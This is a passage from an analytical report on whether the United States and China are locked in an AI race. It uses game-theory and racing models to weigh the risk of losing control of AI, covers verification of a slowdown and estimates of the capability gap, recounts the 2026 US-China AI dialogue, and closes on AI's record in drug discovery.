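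The table assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Suppose instead that racing brings a 50 percent chance of losing control, which would ruin both countries and be worth 0 to each. Winning alone is then worth only 5 on average, and a race between the two is worth 2 to each.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains itself | 7, 7 | 0, 5 |
| America races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

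If America expects China to race, it should still race, because 2 is better than 0. But if it expects China to hold back, it should now hold back too, because 7 is better than 5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare. Each hunter will stay if he trusts the others to stay, and will otherwise go after the hare.

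With these numbers, once the chance of losing control passes 30 percent, winning alone is worth less than the 7 each side gets from mutual restraint. Above that level, the greater the danger, the less sure each side needs to be that the other will hold back. At a 40 percent chance of losing control, America should hold back only if it is at least 71 percent sure that China will. That threshold falls to 50 percent when the chance of losing control is 50 percent, and to 14 percent when it is 80 percent.

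The race-to-win camp accepts that AI is dangerous, which brings its payoffs closer to a stag hunt, though not necessarily all the way. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent, perhaps because they think careful developers will usually succeed, values winning alone at 9. That is still more than the 7 for mutual restraint, so they remain in a prisoner's dilemma. Techno-optimists who think the danger is imaginary are even further from a stag hunt, and they would also value mutual restraint at much less than 7 because of the delay.

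In the tables, foreign domination and human extinction are equally bad, but people disagree about that too. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that an atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. During the Cold War, some Americans took the opposite view, with the slogan "better dead than Red". The more a country fears domination relative to extinction, the more reason it has to race and the more trust it needs before it will hold back.

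Both countries also have to believe in the danger. If American leaders think the chance of losing control is 50 percent but Chinese leaders think it is 5 percent, China values winning alone at 9.5 and will race whatever America does. America then has to race as well, or get nothing. A worried country therefore has a selfish reason to share its evidence of danger with its rival.

### The argument turned against itself

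In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) defend the stag hunt model, which they call a "trust dilemma". They assume, as the racers do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Even then, they argue, a country would have to overcome three dangers before it could benefit from winning.

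The first danger is that a rival attacks before the project is finished. America could avoid this only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, if America could hide the project, or if China thought it might win. Chinese ignorance would contradict the assumption that governments are well informed, and a project this large is unlikely to stay hidden. China would think it might win only if the race were close, in which case America might lose.

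The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. But a sudden leap would leave developers the least time to find methods of control that still worked. The last danger is abuse of power at home, which the public would find harder to prevent if the project were run quickly and in secret.

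They accept that a rational country might race. In their example, America thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its superintelligence would escape control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. America considers that just as bad as losing control of its own, whether China loses control of the system or uses it to dominate America. America therefore builds superintelligence because holding back seems riskier.

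In the same example, an agreement would make holding back the safer choice if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5, even though China might still cheat. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification need not be close to perfect. Their own table gives each country a payoff of 10 if both cooperate, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it cooperates alone. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. The threshold is so low because they value a lone victory at only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. Aschenbrenner would reject that rating because he thinks an American victory could secure the free world.

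*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung co-wrote it, so the papers against racing are less independent of one another than their number suggests.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In standard theory, an investor facing an uncertain and costly mistake should usually wait. The paper adds a large prize for the first to arrive and a catastrophe that would harm everyone, and finds that the players race however large the catastrophe is.

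Racing to deploy a dangerous system can make sense if a rival will deploy one anyway. Suppose America is sure that China will deploy a superintelligence this year, with a 30 percent chance of destroying both countries. If the chance is also 30 percent when America deploys first, the risk is the same either way, and America's choice depends only on the benefit of being first. If American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, America has an even stronger reason to go first, provided that they stay careful while they hurry.

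The stag hunt is consistent with this result, since in both models a country that is certain its rival will race should race too. A greater catastrophe makes mutual restraint more attractive, but it gives no reason for restraint to a country that thinks its rival cannot be restrained. The models differ on whether a government's choice can change what its rival does.

### How competition uses up caution

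Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how careful developers would be in a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each team has a capability that depends on its talent, money and other resources. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down:

score = capability − safety

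The team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of causing one. A disaster gives every team 0, and a safe victory gives the winner 1.

The teams also differ in enmity, which measures how much they mind losing to one another. A team with zero enmity is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

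For example, two teams might have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which both teams know. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the other team could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would give the second team almost a 20 percent chance of a safe victory, which it prefers to losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. The second team then can't overtake it even by abandoning safety altogether, so the leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

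When every team knows the others' capabilities, the general result is:

winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the enmity in the example falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent. This is because the second team minds losing less and is no longer willing to take such large risks. Promises to share the benefits of AI could reduce enmity in this sense, while telling the public that defeat would mean enslavement increases it.

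More teams make the race closer. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the next by an average of one third with two teams and one sixth with five. With an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 percent to 83 percent.

Information also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Both figures are higher when every team knows every capability. A team that cannot see its rivals gains only a little, on average, by giving up some safety, but a team that knows a rival is just behind has to give up nearly all of it to stay ahead. The danger falls if skill counts for more than risk-taking. When capabilities range up to 4 instead of 1, two teams that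 don't know either capability take full precautions, while two that know both still face a risk of about 23 percent.

None of these percentages comes from data about real companies. Teams in the model choose once, cannot negotiate and always lose speed by adding safety, although in practice customers may prefer an AI system that does what they ask. *To regulate or not* (2019) relaxes some of these assumptions. Developers in its model work through a series of steps, and those who skip safety pay less and move faster, but they alone bear the risk. The prize can outweigh everything else when AI supremacy is a few steps away, but the costs and accidents along the way matter more when it is far off. Telling developers that victory is only a year or two off could therefore make them less careful.

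Armstrong and his co-authors' result about information also matters for anyone designing inspections. Confirming that a rival has stopped makes restraint easier, but if inspectors reveal that a rival is almost level and have no power to stop it, the leader could drop its precautions.

### Stopping the race with threats

Countries that don't trust each other could still deter each other by threatening sabotage, as *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 10 to America and mutual restraint is worth 7. Suppose China has a 50 percent chance of wrecking an American project, which would leave America with 2. Racing alone is then worth only 6 on average, so America has a reason to hold back even if its leaders do not believe that AI could escape control.

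Deterrence therefore depends less on what people believe than the stag hunt does, but the threats have to work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that they would. Cyberattacks might not stop a project. Missile strikes might, but both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over data centers that look harmless. Politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction would have no reason to consider one.

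They might change their minds if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and his co-authors compare this to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles off the island. Sabotage would then be most likely when the project was nearly finished, which is also when its owner would fight hardest to protect it. A government threatening sabotage would also have to know how far the rival had got, so deterrence requires much of the same information as a treaty.

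War is one of the three risks in the paper's title. The others are that the United States could lose the race it had started and that both countries could lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues raise all three as objections to Aschenbrenner's plan to win a lead and use part of it to work on safety. The plan works only if China stands aside while America builds superintelligence, and then either accepts American terms or is defeated with bearable losses. It also requires an American government that would use its victory to make AI safe, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares much about alignment.

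Under the "unilateralist's curse", when several developers judge separately whether a system is safe enough to release, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If waiting is the right decision and ten laboratories each have an independent 90 percent chance of reaching it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. This supports the race-to-win camp's claim that a country cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. It also means that building AI first does not make the world safe unless the winner can stop everybody else.

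### Can talk of a race start one?

Racing may also make a rival more likely to race, as *Against racing to AGI* argues. Suppose, as in a stag hunt, that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI as much as Americans do, and will hold back if they think there is at least a 50 percent chance that America will too. They put the chance at 60 percent, so they hold back. Then an American president announces a program to win the race. The Chinese estimate falls to 30 percent, and China starts racing. Americans who predicted this appear to have been right, even though the American program caused China to race.

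In a prisoner's dilemma, a speech about winning would change nothing, because China would race anyway. People who think the US and China are in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore talk about winning without worrying about provoking anyone. If they are wrong, their speeches could cause the race they fear.

The American race to build an atomic bomb before Germany is an uncomfortable precedent, because Germany was barely competing and the race helped to start another with the Soviet Union. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany had decided against a large effort in 1942, and by the end of 1944 American investigators had evidence that it had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost everybody else kept working. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small Soviet program into an urgent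 one.

Stalin already wanted a bomb before Hiroshima and had spies in the American project, so he would probably have built one eventually. It is similarly hard to prove that American race talk is driving China today, because China has its own commercial and military reasons to develop AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgment that the story of a Chinese race was created almost entirely by American-linked actors. Even if that is right, Chinese leaders probably learn more from American export controls and spending than from speeches. The controls may be worth having anyway, but they make it harder to persuade China that America would accept neither country winning.

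Both sides can also suspect the motives of anyone who suggests slowing down. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near a trillion dollars, days before it called on leading laboratories to slow down or pause. The timing proves nothing about Anthropic's sincerity, but an American reader would probably be just as suspicious if a Chinese company had done the same.

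### Verification and cheating

Aschenbrenner rejected the idea of an international treaty in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that if both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Either could break out of an agreement at any time and set off rapid AI self-improvement. Each would know the other could do this, so he expected any agreement to be very unstable if the race was close.

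Aschenbrenner and *The Manhattan Trap* start from nearly the same belief, that superintelligence would be immensely powerful. Katzke and Futerman think this would make governments afraid to build it, while Aschenbrenner thinks it would make them afraid to be second. Governments in a stag hunt have both fears, and which one prevails depends on how much they trust each other.

Race advocates can point to the secret Soviet biological weapons program as a reason to expect cheating on an agreement to slow down. AI development would be easier to hide in some respects, because researchers can look for better training methods on computers that appear to be doing something else. Satellite photographs of a data center don't show which program it is running. China may also keep a secret more easily than the United States, where employees talk to journalists and companies answer to shareholders. The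 American government could therefore keep an agreement while China was breaking it.

Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors wouldn't have to see everything. A project to build superintelligence would need some of the world's largest data centers, which would be hard to hide. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supplement satellite surveillance. No single method would be reliable, but a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

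Imperfect inspection can deter cheating even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose China gets 10 if it cheats undetected, 4 if America finds out in time and resumes racing, and 7 if it keeps the agreement. Cheating is then worth less than complying if detection is more than 50 percent likely. In a stag hunt, China would not want to cheat even if nobody could detect it, because winning alone would be worth only 5. The fear of cheating is therefore mainly a fear that Chinese leaders do not think AI is dangerous, or would stop thinking so once they were ahead. But detection has to come early. If a few months of secret work could produce a decisive advantage, discovering it after six months would be too late.

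Inspections can also reveal military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn how to attack it. A team checking a data center for forbidden training, for example, might come across the army's targeting software. Inspection is easiest for weapons such as nuclear warheads, which look unlike any civilian product and are not used throughout the economy. AI is generally harder to inspect because military and civilian systems look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could be an exception, because a country could keep the largest training projects away from the computers its army uses.

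That would deal with the army's secrets, but it would not separate superintelligence from commercial AI. Companies train frontier models to sell them, and a system on its way to superintelligence could be next year's product. Governments would probably have to limit all very large training projects, and so give up some useful products along with the dangerous ones. Mutual restraint would then be worth less to each side than Katzke and Futerman assume in their table, and each side would need to trust the other more.

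Cheating on a pause would also get easier over time. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A pause would therefore be most useful if researchers spent it learning how to control AI. *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, goes further and has the United States and China open their AI research to each other to prevent a race.

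Some cooperation doesn't need a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or rogue Soviet weapon would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and his co-authors propose sharing alignment methods for the same reason. A rival loses nothing by accepting them, and nobody has to check whether it has slowed down. However, some of these methods also make AI more useful, so sharing them could help the rival catch up.

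### Two kinds of inevitability

The race-to-win camp's claim that China will not slow down if America does is about the next few years, and a treaty that both countries kept would refute it. The techno-optimists' claim that AI cannot be stopped does not depend on distrust between the two governments. Mechanize's founders think such a treaty would only postpone full automation.

Some accelerationists switch between two claims when somebody proposes an agreement with China. They may first say that technology always gets built in the end, but that does not explain why America has to hurry now. If they then say that China will soon win, they are predicting what the Chinese government would do, and diplomats could test that prediction by offering China an agreement.

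| | Techno-optimist camp | Race-to-win camp |
|---|---|---|
| What is inevitable | Full automation, sooner or later | A Chinese effort to build advanced AI, even if America stops |
| By what mechanism | Each invention makes the next possible, and competition rewards those who adopt it | Neither country can trust the other to stop |
| What remains open to choice | The date and some of the details | Which country gets there first, and how carefully |
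| What would refute it | Societies refusing for generations a technology with large, quick benefits and no substitute | China keeping to a verified pause when it could gain by cheating |

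## What China is building and how far behind it is

The claim that America cannot risk slowing down depends on two beliefs, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and that it is close enough to succeed. Either could be true without the other. China's government might be determined to win but lack the computers to do it. Even if the government had no interest in superintelligence, Chinese companies might still overtake American ones that had stopped.

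### What Beijing and Chinese companies want

China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The plan resembles Internet+, a 2015 program for bringing the internet into other industries. Officials want companies across the economy to use AI, mainly to raise growth and cope with an aging population.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, comes closer. It commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without choosing a path. The wording is also vaguer in Chinese. The usual term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which can mean AI with many uses. Even if an official approved the phrase with factory software in mind, a laboratory director could cite it to support a project to build AGI.

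China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave any country a permanent victory. The government has not tried to pool the country's computing power in a single project, a step that Transformer describes as necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. This is good evidence that China has no AI Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies aren't pursuing AGI, since American companies are pursuing it without one.

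Official American documents are sometimes more explicit. Rendall and colleagues quote the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation was not binding, but it is stronger written evidence that the US is racing than the AI+ Initiative is that China is.

Chinese executives are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. At a company conference in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal.

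Chinese AI companies have much less money than American ones. Zhipu raised a total of about $2 billion from its investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the difference between the countries, because Zhipu is fairly small and China also has rich companies such as Alibaba. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and Transformer describes Chinese investment in AGI as a fraction of the Western total.

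The United States also has a large lead in computing power, with 74 percent of the world's total, according to a White House report that *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites from Fortune. Even if China had all the rest, the United States would have nearly three times as much. But China's share doesn't include all the computing power its developers can use, because Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries' data centers.

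Low spending can come from low ambition or from a shortage of chips and money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories because they have so little of it. They do better by spreading AI through industry, where China has plenty of data and engineers. A country that badly wanted to win but could not buy enough chips might do much the same.

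Some prominent Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Both argue that AGI requires a system that can act in the physical world. If they are right, China's investment in robots is partly an investment in AGI, even if officials don't call it that.

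### A dangerous fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the story of a race toward decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks the Chinese government is not pursuing AI for that purpose, and that Americans who believe it is may start the race they fear. Much of the evidence above comes from Transformer's article, which one of his co-authors wrote.

An earlier false alarm came in 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The incident is a reason to ask for evidence from anyone who would profit from today's warnings, though it does not prove that those warnings are false.

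Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council think tank, who is outside the safety movement, reached a similar conclusion about Chinese policy. His *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) separates people who expect AGI soon and would do almost anything to get it first from people who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy. He places most Chinese technologists in the second group, with DeepSeek as an important exception. He found little public evidence that the Chinese state thought an AGI breakthrough was close enough to justify extreme measures. China was building fewer AI data centers than America, and many of the Chinese ones reportedly stood empty.

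But Webster also says the Communist Party sees AGI as a possible threat to political stability, especially if it created other centers of power. Chinese engineers who privately expect AGI therefore have good reason not to promote it, so their silence may not reflect what they believe. Webster cites the China specialist Julian Gewirtz, who has warned that Beijing may be secretly committed to building AGI before America does.

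Such secrecy would weaken the evidence from published plans without making it worthless. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 30 percent chance that China has secretly decided to race. The chance of finding no clear public evidence might be 60 percent if China has made that decision and 95 percent if it hasn't. After looking and finding none, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 21 percent. The numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks the absence of evidence should leave the estimate unchanged has to believe that China could hide such a program perfectly.

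The hawks' better reply is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. Xi could react to an American breakthrough as urgently as Stalin reacted to Hiroshima. Beijing already seems to see some AI as a security matter. It has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. If China did change its mind, it could order its companies to pool their chips within months, but it could not quickly get chips that nobody had made or sold to it.

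Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore has the stronger argument about the Chinese government's present policy. But "fiction" is too strong a word for Chinese companies, some of which openly want AGI. Even without a state program, America could not safely stop for long, because a Chinese company that only wanted to sell a better product could still catch up.

### Why the measures of the gap disagree

The smallest estimate of the American lead comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the index found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. Models from the two countries had also taken turns at the top of various rankings since early 2025.

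A small percentage can hide a large difference in ability. Many public rankings come from websites where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site gives each model a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

If the best model had a score of about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent would be 40 points, and people would prefer the best model's answers about 56 percent of the time. That difference is hardly noticeable in conversation. But most voters ask for things that both models can do well, such as writing an email, so their votes are poor evidence about which model could run a research project.

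Small differences in reliability grow when a task has many steps. Suppose an American model completes each step of a cyberattack correctly 99 percent of the time, a Chinese model does so 98 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the attack. Over ten steps, the American model succeeds 90 percent of the time and the Chinese model 82 percent. Over a hundred steps, the rates fall to 37 and 13 percent. A test of long hacking tasks can therefore show a much wider gap than a test of short questions, even when both tests are accurate. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, and a model that is better at this will have a further advantage on long tasks.

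Data from business use are consistent with this. Kumari cites data from Larridin, which tracks how businesses use AI, showing that several Chinese models could handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it follows at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models. American models kept their lead on the most complex tasks. A company choosing software may care most about the tasks Chinese models can handle, but the race-to-win camp should care more about the rest, which are likely to include the work that would speed up AI research.

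None of these percentages measures time. To find the lag in months, researchers have to measure the time between an American model first reaching a certain level and a Chinese model matching it. A 2.7 percent gap means a three-month lag if American scores take three months to rise by that much, but a year's lag if they take a year.

The answer also depends on which models researchers compare. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open-weight, so outsiders can test them immediately. Researchers therefore often estimate the gap between the countries by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This works only while the best open-weight models are Chinese and China's best models are open-weight. American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. When they do, comparisons of public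 releases make the American lead look shorter than it is. Chinese companies could hold models back too, which would have the opposite effect.

The gap narrowed in the summer of 2026, at least among models the public could use. Qi quotes JPMorgan's judgment that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) "landed close to the US capability frontier". Both were free to download and much cheaper to run. JPMorgan still put America ahead in capability, and Kumari reports that Fortune put American companies "months ahead" in performance. These judgments are consistent with the 2.7 percent figure, because a model can be close in score and still several months behind.

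China's position in chips is much weaker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his government's restrictions, but few people dispute that the gap is large. Chinese models are closer to American ones than Chinese chips are, partly because Chinese developers have found ways to get more out of each chip. American companies also accuse them of copying American models.

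The next Chinese models will be a better test of how much the chips matter. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. Gulf News wrote on December 4 that the latest restrictions had reportedly slowed some Chinese models. Alibaba was training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips of its own design, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. If these models arrive late or perform badly, the American lead will probably grow. If they match American models, the restrictions will have delayed China less than their supporters hoped.

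Counting chips is still easier than judging what models can do with them. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and they expect governments to disagree about who is ahead. American leaders may rush unnecessarily if they see only a small difference in model scores, or think they have years to spare if they rely on the chip figures.

### Beijing's reply, and the talks

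When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Chinese commentators treated his proposal and Washington's refusal as two versions of the same policy. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst whom Qi quotes in Global Times, said a leader with a shrinking advantage wants its rivals to slow down. He did not expect any company to slow itself down. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper AI regulation.

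Global Times generally prints what the government is willing to let people read, so these remarks are evidence of Beijing's public line rather than of private debate. But the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei combined his request with a call for tighter limits on the chips China can buy. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should welcome a slowdown designed to keep it behind.

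American talk of winning also creates problems for Chinese safety advocates. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its *AI Action Plan*, whose opening line describes a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. This is a single anecdote, but in a stag hunt, advocates of restraint on each side need to show their own government evidence that the other side is willing to cooperate.

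The two governments still held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, when Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed it during trade negotiations in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese report on a Commerce Ministry briefing. Earlier that year, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later in September, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

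The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the American name does not mean that the two sides are discussing superintelligence in the usual sense. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo welcomed further talks but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. China has more allies there than in bilateral talks with the United States.

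On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued the new chip rules, which Beijing opposed. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi asked for more coordination to keep AI "under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

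Bessent told CNBC afterward that the two presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. It was the most concrete result of the meeting, but neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. An army could claim to comply by having an officer approve every strike a machine recommends, even if the officer had only two seconds to decide.

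Trump sent mixed signals about going further. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules, as The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports. But at the Shenzhen summit he said America opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave November 27 as the date of the next round. Neither government seems to have published any result from it by early December, when Guo was accusing Washington of building a "technological iron curtain". In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss the duties developers must fulfill before they release a system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

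Kumari summarizes a range of possible agreements that Amodei has described. The easier ones would ban certain dangerous uses of AI or have countries test models for severe risks. Limiting how fast AI may improve itself would be harder, and limiting the overall pace of development harder still, because either side could gain so much by cheating. The understandings reached so far are of the easier kind. They are useful, since each country benefits from hearing quickly about the other's accidents, but they do not limit what anyone may build. They are also not evidence that China would refuse a verified slowdown, because neither government appears to have offered one.

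### How long could America slow down?

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. His limit is easy to express. If full speed is 1, and the lead is the number of months of progress at that speed that separate the two countries, then:

months until China draws level = lead ÷ (China's speed − America's speed)

If China continues at full speed, the results are as follows.

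| American lead | America stops completely | America goes at half speed | America goes at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Whether America slows down or stops completely, it gains about as much extra time for safety work as the lead it gives up. With a six-month lead, it could go at half speed for a year. It would make six months' worth of progress in twelve months, so researchers would have six more months than usual to make those models safe. A complete stop would also give them six extra months, but it could last only half as long.

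The race-to-win camp would not want to use America's whole lead for safety work. If America led by six months and insisted on keeping three in reserve, it would have three extra months for that work. That is enough time to retrain a model and test it again, but probably not to solve a hard scientific problem.

China might also slow down if America did. Suppose that tighter chip restrictions, and fewer new American models to learn from, cut Chinese progress to 80 percent of full speed. With a six-month lead, America could then go at half speed for 20 months and gain ten months for safety. Theft would reduce these figures, and so would much higher Chinese spending on AI. Amodei thinks tighter controls could widen the lead over the next three to five years. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which is Anthropic's target, would allow a much longer slowdown than the present lead does.

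Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China. The evidence supports him if he meant a unilateral moratorium lasting years. But if American companies are months ahead, as Fortune and JPMorgan's analysis suggest, they could delay a dangerous model for several weeks and keep their lead. They could also follow Amodei's pacing without losing it, provided the slowdown stays small or China joins in.

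Being overtaken would also matter less if China is doing what its published plans describe. A Chinese company that had the best chatbot for a few months would take some customers from American companies, but it would not gain a decisive strategic advantage unless its models could also greatly accelerate research and the government chose to exploit them. The danger of losing the lead depends on China's aims as well as the size of the gap, and American officials are uncertain about both. An official who thinks the lead could be three to twelve months, and who will not risk losing it, can count on only three. Better measurements could therefore give America more time for safety without it having to extend its lead.

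## What an earlier arrival would save and what it would risk

If AI were delayed so that researchers could make it safer, people would go on dying of diseases that a more advanced AI might have cured. Techno-optimists count those deaths against any delay. Whether the deaths outweigh the added safety depends on how many of them AI would prevent and how much danger the delay would remove.

### What AI has done for medicine

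AI's clearest success in saving lives so far involved an existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to look for medicines that might work against Covid-19 and picked baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. Britain's RECOVERY trial later gave a randomly chosen half of about 8,000 hospital patients baricitinib on top of their usual treatment. Within 28 days, 12 percent of those patients had died, compared with 14 percent of the rest.

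New drugs take longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to block and to design rentosertib, the drug that blocks it. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a trial published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses. Neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were somewhat more common at the higher doses. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more than before, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less.

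That is encouraging, because patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But the groups were tiny, their margins of error overlapped, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients will live longer. By the end of 2025 no regulator had approved a new molecule designed by AI, although Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which chemists designed largely by computer, had succeeded in late-stage trials.

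Jayatunga and colleagues reported in a 2024 article in Drug Discovery Today that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the usual rate. Only about 40 percent passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, and this is roughly the same as for other drugs. The phase 2 figure is based on about ten drugs, so it could easily change. So far, though, AI seems better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will work.

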